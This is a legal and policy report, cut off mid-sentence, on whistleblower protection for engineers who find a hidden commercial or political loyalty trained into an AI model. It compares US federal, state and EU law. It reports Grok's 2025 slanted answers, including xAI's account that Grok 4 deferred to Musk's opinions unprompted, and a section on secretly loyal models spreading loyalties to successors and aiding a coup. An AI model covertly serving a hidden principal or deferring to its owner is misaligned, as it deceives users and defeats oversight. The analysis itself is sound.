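### The bills in December 2026

In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending.

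The other route was the defence bill, to which Grassley offered an amendment, but nothing indicates that senators had adopted it. The House passed its version of the bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared in October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text in late November. The main AI dispute in those talks appears to have been over chip exports to China. No final text seems to have appeared by early December, so the amendment could still be included, but its prospects look poor.

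The House proposals have moved slowly too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills carrying most of the Great American AI Act, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The draft's whistleblower section seems to have dropped out when the draft was split into separate bills. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The changes it lists concern state law, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, not whistleblowers.

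Any bill not enacted by 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, with a new number and new committee votes. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Coons will be in the majority, while Grassley will lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write legislation.

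Democrats will still need Republican votes, because opponents can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties, which gives it a better chance than most AI legislation. President Trump would also have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. In February his administration opposed a Utah bill on frontier AI that would have let whistleblowers sue, calling the bill "unfixable". The reported part of its letter doesn't show whether it objected to the whistleblower clause.

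## Why do catastrophic-risk laws leave out commercial and political manipulation?

Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters, which they measured in deaths, injuries and lost property. California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of harm, and it barely covers a model whose hidden loyalty shifts millions of purchases or votes. There are good reasons to limit the risks an AI company must plan for, but they are much weaker as reasons to limit what an employee may report.

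### One definition in three states

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill legislators first passed set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covered almost any intentional crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention, so it might have applied to an assistant that defrauded millions of customers of a few dollars each. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment substituted California's definition, which lowers the casualty threshold to 50 but requires the harm to come from a single incident.

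The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no whistleblower section, but it leaves rights under other laws intact. An employee who reports a breach of the act can therefore rely on section 740, New York's general whistleblower law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the third state law built on the same template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies SB 53's protection for covered employees. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act so that any employee, whatever their job, may report a violation of the new Act in good faith. The general law also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger", without setting a minimum number of casualties.

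| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the frontier law regulates | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower section in that law | Covered employees only | None | Covered employees; a linked amendment protects all employees who report violations |
| General state law protects reports of lawful dangers | No | Yes | Yes |
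| Frontier law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

An engineer in Chicago will therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco for reporting a dangerous command model. But Illinois companies need not publish a safety framework until 2028, so until then nobody can report a breach of one under the Act. The Act also exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but apparently by mistake it cites section 30, which has nothing to do with reports, instead of section 20. A court would probably correct this, but an employee worried about exposure might not want to rely on that.

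### Millions of purchases and 10,000 votes

Suppose 100 million people use the company's assistant, and each asks it for ten product recommendations a year. If the commercial loyalty changes what they buy in 3 percent of cases, it diverts 30 million purchases a year. If each diverted purchase leaves the buyer $15 worse off, customers lose $450 million a year, and the total passes $1 billion after about 27 months.

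The loss still fails the test, because it comes from 30 million separate conversations a year. The $15 is also hard to prove, because it is the difference between what the buyer got and what they would have bought after honest advice, and many buyers will be happy with the owner's product. If the loyalty changed only 1 percent of purchases, the yearly loss would be $150 million, and few people outside the company could tell which estimate was right. Rivals could measure their lost sales more easily, but a lost sale is not obviously a loss of property.

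Changed votes fit the test even less well. About 5 million people in Georgia voted in the 2020 presidential election, and Joe Biden won the state by 11,779 votes. In a similar contest, 2 million voters might ask the assistant about the candidates, and its slant might persuade one in 200 of them to switch sides. Those 10,000 switches would move the margin by 20,000 votes and could change the winner. The margin would shift by only 0.4 percentage points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

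Under all three laws the harm is zero, because nobody has died and a vote is not property. The persuasion rate is an assumption, but even a tenth of it would move the margin by 2,000 votes, more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida in 2000.

### Why legislators kept the test narrow

Catastrophic-risk laws leave out commercial and political manipulation because different laws address different harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. On this view, commercial manipulation belongs under consumer law, which covers it when the company has broken a promise. No equivalent body of law covers political manipulation.

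A narrow definition also makes it clearer to companies what the law covers. A large frontier developer must write procedures for every risk within the definition, and in New York and Illinois it can face a penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its lawyers can apply a threshold of 50 casualties more easily than a phrase like "political manipulation".

An employer doesn't need a casualty threshold to know whether it is punishing someone for a report. The threshold makes the law less certain for the employee, who must predict the size of a disaster that has not happened. The danger must also involve conduct on the law's list. LawAI gives the example of a model that can help terrorists build conventional explosives, which an early draft of SB 53 did not cover. The enacted list would not cover it either, however many people the explosives might kill.

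Their narrow scope also helped these laws win votes. Republicans and Democrats can agree more easily about biological weapons than about whether an AI model's summary of a tax bill is fair. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that SB 315 passed with broad bipartisan support and the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, presented it as a safeguard against "a preventable catastrophe", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

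California's experience supports this argument less clearly. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, but it did so before the September 2025 cuts. Those cuts were a response to industry opposition, not to a partisan split in the Senate. Grassley's federal bill is bipartisan even though it sets no casualty threshold.

Defenders of a threshold also worry about weak or harmful reports. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's algorithms by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help a hostile government reproduce it. These concerns are serious, but they justify restricting who receives a report, not what it may be about. Illinois legislators kept the general Whistleblower Act's broader danger standard when they added the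 AI clause to it, which suggests that they did not find that standard unworkable.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's standard "prohibitively high" and lists harms the standard misses, including biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health. The piece overstates the gap because it ignores the protection for people who report breaches of the transparency rules. But neither example would meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

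### Does the First Amendment protect a political slant?

Even a well-drafted definition would face a constitutional problem if it covered political bias. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. A state that required balanced answers from a chatbot could expect to lose on that reasoning.

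Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are the company's speech. The *Moody* majority did not address algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company that leaves the judgement to an AI system is expressing anything itself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot. The federal judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and the parties later settled. Election laws have done badly in court. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material in August 2025.

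The chief executive's order may strengthen the company's First Amendment claim, because a person decided what the model should favour, much as a newspaper's owner chooses its editorial line. An accidental bias would express nobody's opinion. But the company has hidden the choice, which makes its claim harder to defend. If it has also sold the model as neutral, it cannot rely on the First Amendment to defend a false claim about its product.

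A whistleblower law avoids most of this problem because it regulates how the company treats its staff rather than the model's answers. In *Associated Press v. NLRB* (1937), the Supreme Court rejected the news agency's argument that press freedom allowed it to fire an editorial employee for union activity. But the Court stressed that the agency could still dismiss an editor who would not follow its editorial policy. By analogy, a law could probably protect an engineer who reports a political slant to the authorities, but it would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if it protected one who refused to train the model to have that slant.

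### Could a secret loyalty help someone seize power?

The most ambitious case for wider laws concerns the command version. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, on which *Secretly loyal AIs* draws heavily. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that took over their work might not refuse. A chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in one model. That model could help build its successors and pass the loyalty on, until secretly loyal systems were working inside the armed forces.

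California's test could already cover a violent coup by a model in military use, since the model would threaten more than 50 casualties and would arguably evade its user's control. But a bloodless seizure of power might fail the test, because the definition counts only casualties and property damage. An engineer would also probably see the scheme much earlier, as an odd instruction about an ordinary commercial model, and could not name the incident in which anyone would die.

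*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls secret loyalties a neglected threat and says researchers should prioritize them. Its argument relies on speculation about how far AI will replace soldiers and officials, but even a small chance that someone could use secretly loyal AIs to seize power would justify protecting people who report them. The argument gives much weaker support for a special law on commercial manipulation, such as biased recommendations for accounting software.

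### What election and foreign-agent law would catch

If covert political manipulation of a model breaks election law, an engineer can report it under California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 or the Illinois Whistleblower Act without having to show that it poses a danger.

Federal law prohibits corporations from contributing to candidates, and a free service can be a contribution. In 2022 the Republican National Committee complained to the Federal Election Commission that Gmail's spam filter was catching far more Republican than Democratic fundraising emails. The commission dismissed the complaint after finding that Google had commercial reasons for its filter. An engineer who was ordered to help a candidate could supply the evidence of political purpose that was missing in that case.

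That would help most if the chief executive had arranged the slant with the campaign. Even then, the company might argue that the commission's rules on coordination largely exempt what an organisation publishes on its own website. If the executive acted alone, the law would cover very little. Since *Citizens United* (2010), corporations have been free to spend independently on elections. They must report such spending when it expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat, which a subtle slant does not do.

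The tax bill example falls outside these rules because no candidate is involved. It looks more like lobbying, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts written information that congressional staff have specifically requested, and the assistant's summary seems to fit that exemption.

Whether rules on foreign influence apply depends on who is behind the manipulation. Foreign nationals may not take part in a company's decisions about election spending, so a chief executive who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident might break the law where an American would not. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who conduct political activities in the United States for a foreign principal to register and label their material. It would cover an executive who slanted the model at a foreign government's request, but not one promoting their own opinions. In February 2025 Attorney General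 Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under the Act for conduct resembling traditional espionage. State law would still protect a report of a violation, even if no prosecution followed.

### How a legislature could close the gap

The simplest change would be to protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, with no casualty figure. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends this protection however the danger comes about, citing New York's law as a model, and treats SB 53's wording as a lower standard. The change would help with many command models but leave out most commercial and political loyalties. New York's law had the same limit before its 2022 reform, when it did not protect people who reported offences "from sexual harassment to tax evasion", according to legislative papers quoted in a decision published by the New York State Unified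 Court System.

Legislators could instead require companies to disclose the loyalties they train into models. The three frontier laws already require a transparency report listing a new model's intended uses, and they could require the report to list any objective of favouring a particular person, company, party or cause. Hiding a loyalty would then violate all three laws, and the general whistleblower laws would protect anyone who reported it. The duty would have to be in the statute because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, a company can drop one of its own commitments under SB 53 by publishing a new policy. For similar reasons, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objected when the California expert panel's draft seemed to protect only reports of conduct that broke company policy.

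Requiring companies to disclose information raises a separate free-speech question. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked a requirement that social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. A duty to rate a model's political bias would probably fail too. A duty to disclose the training instruction would have a better chance, because whether the company gave it is a question of fact.

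The narrowest option is to protect reports of any concealed change in a model's objectives without changing companies' duties. The engineer would not have to identify a broken law, estimate a loss or wait for the model's release. But developers constantly adjust training objectives and keep most of the details confidential for ordinary commercial reasons. Protection would therefore have to be limited to changes that favour a particular person or cause and that the company hides from users or its own safety staff. To protect trade secrets, reports could go to a designated office that keeps the engineer's information confidential, but if companies had no duty to disclose these changes, the office might have no violation to act on.

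## What must a whistleblower believe, and show, if intent cannot be proved?

The engineer does not have to prove that anyone meant to rig the model. Most of the laws that protect reports require only good grounds at the time of the report, and some violations, such as misleading consumers, do not depend on intent. Intent matters most in a report of fraud, and federal appeals courts disagree about how much an employee must know about that intent. An engineer who heard the chief executive give the order would have little difficulty showing it. But most people who noticed a hidden loyalty would have only a suspicious pattern in the model's answers, with several possible innocent explanations.

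### One behaviour, several causes

Suppose an assistant starts recommending its owner's accounting program much more often after an update. The company's staff may have written the sample answers and mentioned the software they knew best. The scoring system may reward answers that contain a working link, and only the owner's program has one inside the assistant. A product manager may have asked the team to "make sure it knows our new features", and somebody may have turned that request into thousands of examples in which the owner's program is the right answer. A secret order from the chief executive would lead to similar examples and much the same answers.

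Outside tests measure only a model's answers, so they cannot tell these causes apart. Lamerton and Roger knew why their models were disloyal only because they had trained them to be. Inside a company, the training records might show who added which data and when, if the engineer can lawfully look at them.

### Grok's political turns in 2025

Grok drew news coverage several times in 2025 for politically loaded answers, and xAI's explanations varied. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation) included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

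On 14 May, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary (Platformer, *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. It admitted that somebody had bypassed the review process for such changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). It did not name the person (*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*) or say whether the same change explained an answer in which Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025).

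In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI attributed this to outdated code that made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users. Days later, xAI said Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions because it inferred, from having been built by xAI, that it should align itself with the company. In November, Grok rated Musk above famous athletes and thinkers, and Musk blamed users for manipulating it with adversarial prompts.

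All these explanations may be true, and the one about Grok 4 is a warning because it describes a model that deferred to its owner without being told to. But outsiders could not check most of them, and Grok's own answers conflicted. Its answer to CNBC, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, was that nobody had programmed it to promote the genocide claim, but its answer to other users was that its prompt required it to accept the claim as real. xAI then promised to publish its system prompts, which would reveal another change to the prompt but not a preference in the weights.

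If an xAI employee had reported on the day of the May incident that Grok was pushing a political claim on users and that somebody had bypassed review, the report would have matched what xAI admitted a day later. A report that Musk had ordered it would have rested on his known opinions, and no public evidence has since supported that claim. The legal tests favour employees who report what they have grounds for and label the rest as suspicion.

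### Reasonable cause in California

Justice Liu (2023), in *P. ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, wrote that "reasonable cause" in section 1102.5 means objective reasonableness. The employee must actually believe the report, and a reasonable person must be able to share that belief. The section also forbids an employer to retaliate because it thinks an employee *may* report something. An engineer fired for that reason while still running tests can therefore have a claim if the tests already give reasonable cause.

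A jury normally decides whether a belief was reasonable. A judge can decide only if the evidence leaves no room for a reasonable difference of opinion, as in *Christopher Veto v. The Boeing Company* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours. Christopher Veto had complained more than a dozen times that he could smell marijuana at work. Investigators found nothing, he had never seen anyone use it, and 14 people who sat near the colleague he suspected had reported no suspicion. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which other members of the employee's team may also have thought they were breaking the law. The decision sets no precedent, but it shows the value of colleagues who have seen the same thing. An engineer who suspects a hidden loyalty is better placed than Veto, because colleagues can check the suspicion by rerunning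 a test of the model.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may use a large developer's anonymous internal process if they believe "in good faith" that their information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules, according to the text on FindLaw. But the ban on retaliation protects only employees with reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest hunch may therefore properly use the process, but has no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation, which might turn the hunch into reasonable cause or give them a good reason to drop it.

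The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, now pending in Congress, would not repeat this split. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill's test as good faith, but the bill's text uses a reasonable belief standard.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the missing proof of intent

To be protected by section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee of a listed company who reports fraud must have a sincere and objectively reasonable belief that there was a violation. The belief can be mistaken. The leading decision is *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), in which two employees of a clinical research company had reported colleagues for recording false trial data. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, abandoned an older rule that a complaint must relate "definitively and specifically" to a type of fraud listed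 in the section. The law firm Ogletree explains that, under the new test, the employee must show that a reasonable person with the same training and experience would hold the belief in the same circumstances.

Under that test, a post-training engineer is expected to know how models go wrong, but not securities law. An engineer who made an accusation without considering a faulty scoring system as a possible cause would therefore look less reasonable than a salesperson who made the same accusation.

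An employee who reports fraud can rarely know whether an executive's deception was deliberate. In *Rhinehimer v. U.S. Bancorp Investments* (2015), a financial adviser had complained that a colleague sold unsuitable investments to an elderly client. The adviser knew nothing about the colleague's intent, but the appeals court for Michigan, Ohio and two other states held that this did not matter. The appeals court for Pennsylvania has similarly reasoned that employees may have no access to evidence of intent.

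The Ninth Circuit is stricter because it expects the employee's theory to approximate the basic elements of the fraud, and intent is one of them. An engineer in San Francisco therefore needs some sign that the deception was deliberate, which an engineer in Detroit may not need. Employees in the Ninth Circuit still don't have to show actual fraud or cite a section of the legal code, as the court held in 2009 when it revived the case of two company lawyers, Lena and Shawn Van Asdale, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Ninth Circuit rules for SOX whistleblower* (2009).

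An employee of a listed company can also lose because the matter seems too small or too remote from investors. Justia's *Beacom v. Oracle America, Inc* (2016) summarises a case in which the court adopted the *Sylvester* test but still ruled against an employee who had accused Oracle of inflating sales projections, because the sums were minor for a company of that size. Proskauer's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Rejection of Employee's SOX Claim* describes how a senior analyst at Office Depot lost in Florida's federal appeals court in 2023. He had reported two possible errors in "Sales Lift", a figure that measured the benefit of closing redundant stores. Epstein Becker Green's *Eleventh Circuit Adopts Employer-Friendly Standard for Establishing Key Element* concludes that employees in that circuit must link their belief to the elements of securities fraud and support it with evidence. An engineer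 who reported only a strange number would face the same problem.

The False Claims Act has a less demanding standard. The Ninth Circuit held in *Moore v. California Institute of Technology* (2002) that it is enough if the employee believes in good faith, and a reasonable employee might believe, that the employer is possibly defrauding the government.

### Reasonable grounds in Europe

Article 6 of the EU whistleblower directive requires whistleblowers to have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. The directive's preamble explains that it protects people who make an honest mistake but not those who knowingly report false information (European Union, 2019). Motives are irrelevant under the directive, so an engineer who detests the chief executive's politics can still qualify. American companies often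 use a grudge as evidence that the employee did not sincerely believe the report.

Under the European Union's consolidated text, "reasonable suspicions" also count as information on a breach. An engineer can therefore report the test results as fact and a secret order as a suspicion, but needs suitable grounds for each.

### When the whistleblower is wrong

Under every one of these standards, a whistleblower can make a reasonable mistake about the facts and still be protected. An engineer who reports a hidden loyalty that turns out to be the result of a faulty scoring system is still protected, because the belief is judged by what the engineer knew at the time. Repeating the accusation after a credible investigation is riskier, as Veto's case shows, but Boeing's investigators were not the people he accused. If the chief executive's deputy investigates the chief executive's order and finds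 nothing, a court has less reason to expect the engineer to accept the result.

California also protects whistleblowers who make reasonable mistakes about the law. Manuel Contreras discovered that a produce company, Green Thumb, was paying him less than colleagues who did similar work, and he complained that this broke the state's Equal Pay Act. The Act prohibits only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, which he had not alleged, so he was mistaken. Green Thumb dismissed him. A jury found for him, the trial judge overturned the verdict on his whistleblower claim, and in December 2025 the Court of Appeal restored it (Ettinger, 2025).

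The appeal judges noted that a deputy labor commissioner had told Contreras the company might be breaking the law, and that he had read an official FAQ that a layperson could easily misunderstand. CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025) quotes them as allowing for mistakes about the law, the facts or both. Plaintiff Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026) reports their caveat that a layperson's misreading of the law may sometimes be unreasonable.

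This ruling helps most with the political version of the order. An engineer who mistakes the FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy for binding law has made much the same mistake as Contreras. But the employee must be able to point to a real law. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* notes that the court agreed with Green Thumb that nobody can rely on a perceived violation of a law that does not exist. An employee who says only "It must be illegal to slant a summary of a tax bill" would probably fail for that reason.

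### From 31 to 58 percent

A hypothetical listed company in San Francisco tells the public that its assistant "does not favour our own products". An engineer on the post-training team, who is a covered employee under SB 53, asks the assistant the same 1,000 shopping questions before and after an update. The old version recommends the company's product in 310 answers and the new one in 580.

Chance cannot explain this. Even in the least striking case, in which all 310 old recommendations disappeared and 580 new ones appeared on other questions, 890 answers changed. If those changes were random, about 445 would have gone each way, give or take 15. The 580 new recommendations exceed 445 by nine times that margin.

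The engineer then finds three more pieces of evidence. First, a training file contains 6,000 rated examples that nearly always prefer the owner's product, and nobody has recorded who made it or why. Next, a manager says not to enter the file in the training log. Finally, the engineer sees a message in which the chief executive orders the preference and tells staff to keep it secret. The table shows when the engineer probably meets each test. No court has ruled on such facts.

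| Law | What the engineer reports | Test probably met with |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | A false promise to consumers | The test results |
| EU directive, for an engineer in Dublin | Misleading consumers | The test results |
| EU directive, for an engineer in Dublin | Incomplete AI Act documentation | The training file |
| SB 53, internal process | An unapproved change to the model | The training file |
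| SB 53, protection from retaliation | The same | The instruction not to log it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, for an engineer in Detroit | Wire fraud | The training file |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, in San Francisco | Wire fraud | The instruction not to log it |

The test results are enough for a consumer-law report because the promise is misleading whether the model's behaviour was ordered or accidental. The company could reply that its product had improved, so the engineer should check whether the product's price or features changed between the two tests. If the company had instead promised "we do not *train* our models to favour our products", the results alone would be weak evidence that the promise was misleading, because they don't show how the models were trained.

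The engineer can also make intent easier to show by telling a manager about the results. If the company then keeps repeating the promise, it does so knowing the promise is false, even if the bias began as an accident.

The training file makes an accident in the scoring system less likely, but a careless colleague could have made the file. The instruction not to log it is much harder to explain innocently. Suppose that, after the test, the engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody rigged the model on purpose. If such a file is three times as likely to exist when somebody did as when nobody did, it raises the engineer's estimate to 25 percent. If an instruction not to log it is ten times as likely, that raises the estimate further, to about 77 percent. The ratios are guesses, and courts attach no percentage to reasonable belief. The deputy commissioner in Contreras's case had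 said only that the company *might* be breaking the law.

The manager's reason for the instruction matters less under SB 53. If the company's published safety framework requires staff to log and approve every change to the weights, leaving the file out breaches the framework even if the manager was only in a hurry.

The engineer already meets every test in the table before the written order turns up. The order would matter far more if the company had promised nothing, because the engineer would then need evidence that the company was actively concealing the preference. It would also help an engineer who only refused to use the file and so had to show an actual violation.

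## When can a whistleblower go around the company's own channels?

An engineer in California can go straight to the state's Attorney General without telling anyone at the company. New York usually expects employees to tell the employer first, but its exceptions would likely apply if the chief executive secretly ordered the manipulation. EU law also allows employees to report directly to the authorities, and under strict conditions it protects people who go to the press. American laws covering private-sector employees generally don't protect reports to journalists.

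Whether the engineer reports internally first matters because the teams that receive internal reports usually answer to the chief executive, who in this case has the most reason to delete the training file and the most power to punish the engineer.

### SB 53's anonymous process

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process. Each developer must give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and at least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing (section 1107.1, reproduced on FindLaw).

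The quarterly duty is probably the most useful part for the engineer, because it brings the report to outside directors, who can dismiss a chief executive. But the board may not hear about it for three months, and the company could release the model before then.

The exception for accused officers gives whistleblowers limited protection. It removes the duty to show those officers the report but doesn't forbid anyone to do so. It covers only the person accused, so the chief executive's deputy and closest ally on the board still receive the report. It also applies only if the report accuses the officer. If the engineer has found the unlogged training file but hasn't seen the written order, a cautious report would describe the file and accuse nobody, and the company would then have to share it with the chief executive. An engineer with grounds to suspect the chief executive is therefore safer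 including that suspicion in the report and identifying it as a suspicion.

The Act requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't define "reasonable". LawAI points out that a company could put its own lawyers in charge, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. A company lawyer's client is the company. Professional rules generally require a lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously injure the company to report it to more senior people and, if necessary, to the board. That duty can help the engineer, but the lawyer owes the engineer no loyalty and may have to help the company defend itself against the engineer's claim.

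LawAI also thinks companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a small group of covered employees can use the process, and the Act doesn't expressly forbid them to try. The risk is greater here because the chief executive gave the order to very few people, so it would be obvious who wrote a report that quotes it. A report about the training file would be harder to trace, unless the company records who opened it. Anonymity can also make a retaliation claim harder to prove, because an engineer who loses their job must show that the company knew or suspected who made the report.

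### Starting with the authorities

The table compares the main laws. Where the engineer need not tell the company first, the report must still meet the law's other conditions.

| Law | Must the engineer tell the company first? | Report to a member of Congress | Report to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Uncertain | Not protected |
| California, section 1102.5 | No | Clearly protected only as part of an official inquiry | Not protected |
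| New York, section 740 | Usually, with exceptions | Protected | Not protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Protected | Not protected |
| Dodd-Frank | No, but must tell the SEC | Not enough by itself | Not protected |
| EU directive | No | Not protected | Protected on conditions |

SB 53 expressly allows covered employees to use the whistleblower hotline run by California's Attorney General. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but not afterwards. LawAI's criticism that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirements is therefore slightly too harsh.

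New York protects a report to a public body only if the employee first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and gave the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. This requirement does not apply if there is an "imminent and serious danger" to public health or safety. It also does not apply if the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to "destruction of evidence or other concealment", or that the supervisor is "already aware" of the practice and won't correct it. Two other exceptions cover danger to children and physical harm.

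If the engineer's supervisor passed on the order, the supervisor is aware of it. If the chief executive bypassed the supervisor, the company could argue that the engineer should have told the supervisor first. The engineer would then rely on the exception for concealment, because a supervisor would probably have to raise the matter with the chief executive, who has already told staff to keep it secret and could have the file deleted. The exception for imminent danger would help only with a command model used somewhere such as a hospital or a power grid.

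In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to send confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The invitation doesn't change section 740, so an engineer who uses the portal without telling the employer still needs to qualify for one of its exceptions.

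Dodd-Frank does not protect an engineer who has reported only to the company, which is a reason to contact the SEC early. Under the SEC's award rules, however, an engineer who reports internally and then to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of the internal report, though this rule does not protect the engineer's job in the meantime.

The compliance officer who receives the engineer's report could become a whistleblower too. The SEC normally doesn't pay awards to compliance staff for what they learn through their work, but it makes exceptions if 120 days have passed since they raised the matter with senior people at the company, or if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation. A compliance officer who saw the chief executive suppress the report might qualify.

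AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal reports are riskier than external ones. Most whistleblowers start inside, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if both routes were equally dangerous. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had first tried to solve the problem within their organisation.

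AIWI offers more persuasive practical advice, suggesting that insiders ask how likely it is that senior management doesn't know about the problem. Internal reporting works best when leaders would want to stop the reported conduct, but in this case the leader ordered it.

In the EU, Article 10 of the whistleblower directive lets the engineer report directly to a national authority, and the engineer can use the AI Office's online tool on the same terms. Member states must encourage people to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Neither condition is met if the chief executive is responsible for the breach.

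### Reports to Congress

Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body that is conducting "an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". An engineer who answers a Senate committee's questions about hidden loyalties is therefore clearly protected, but one who writes to a senator unprompted may not be. Federal law protects engineers at listed companies and federal contractors in both cases. For others in California, the safest course is to send the same report to the Attorney General. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect their unprompted letters to senators too.

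Federal criminal law gives some protection to employees in every state. Gitau and colleagues point to a provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The provision applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so it would cover an engineer in Austin who told the FBI that the order was wire fraud. It does not cover a letter to Congress or a report of a danger that breaks no law, and only prosecutors can bring charges.

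### Going to the press

Two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them, because Congress listed the permitted recipients and left out the media. An engineer in San Francisco who told a journalist about a fraud on investors would lose for the same reason.

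The main federal whistleblower laws for private employees do not protect disclosure directly to the public, but the law for federal workers can. Gitau and colleagues describe such protection as unprecedented in the United States, which is not true for federal workers. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting security on overnight flights. An official at a federal agency who discovered that its AI model was slanted could therefore be protected for telling a newspaper, provided that no statute or classification order kept the information secret, but the company engineer who built the model would not be.

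Article 15 of the EU directive protects a public disclosure if any of these conditions is met:

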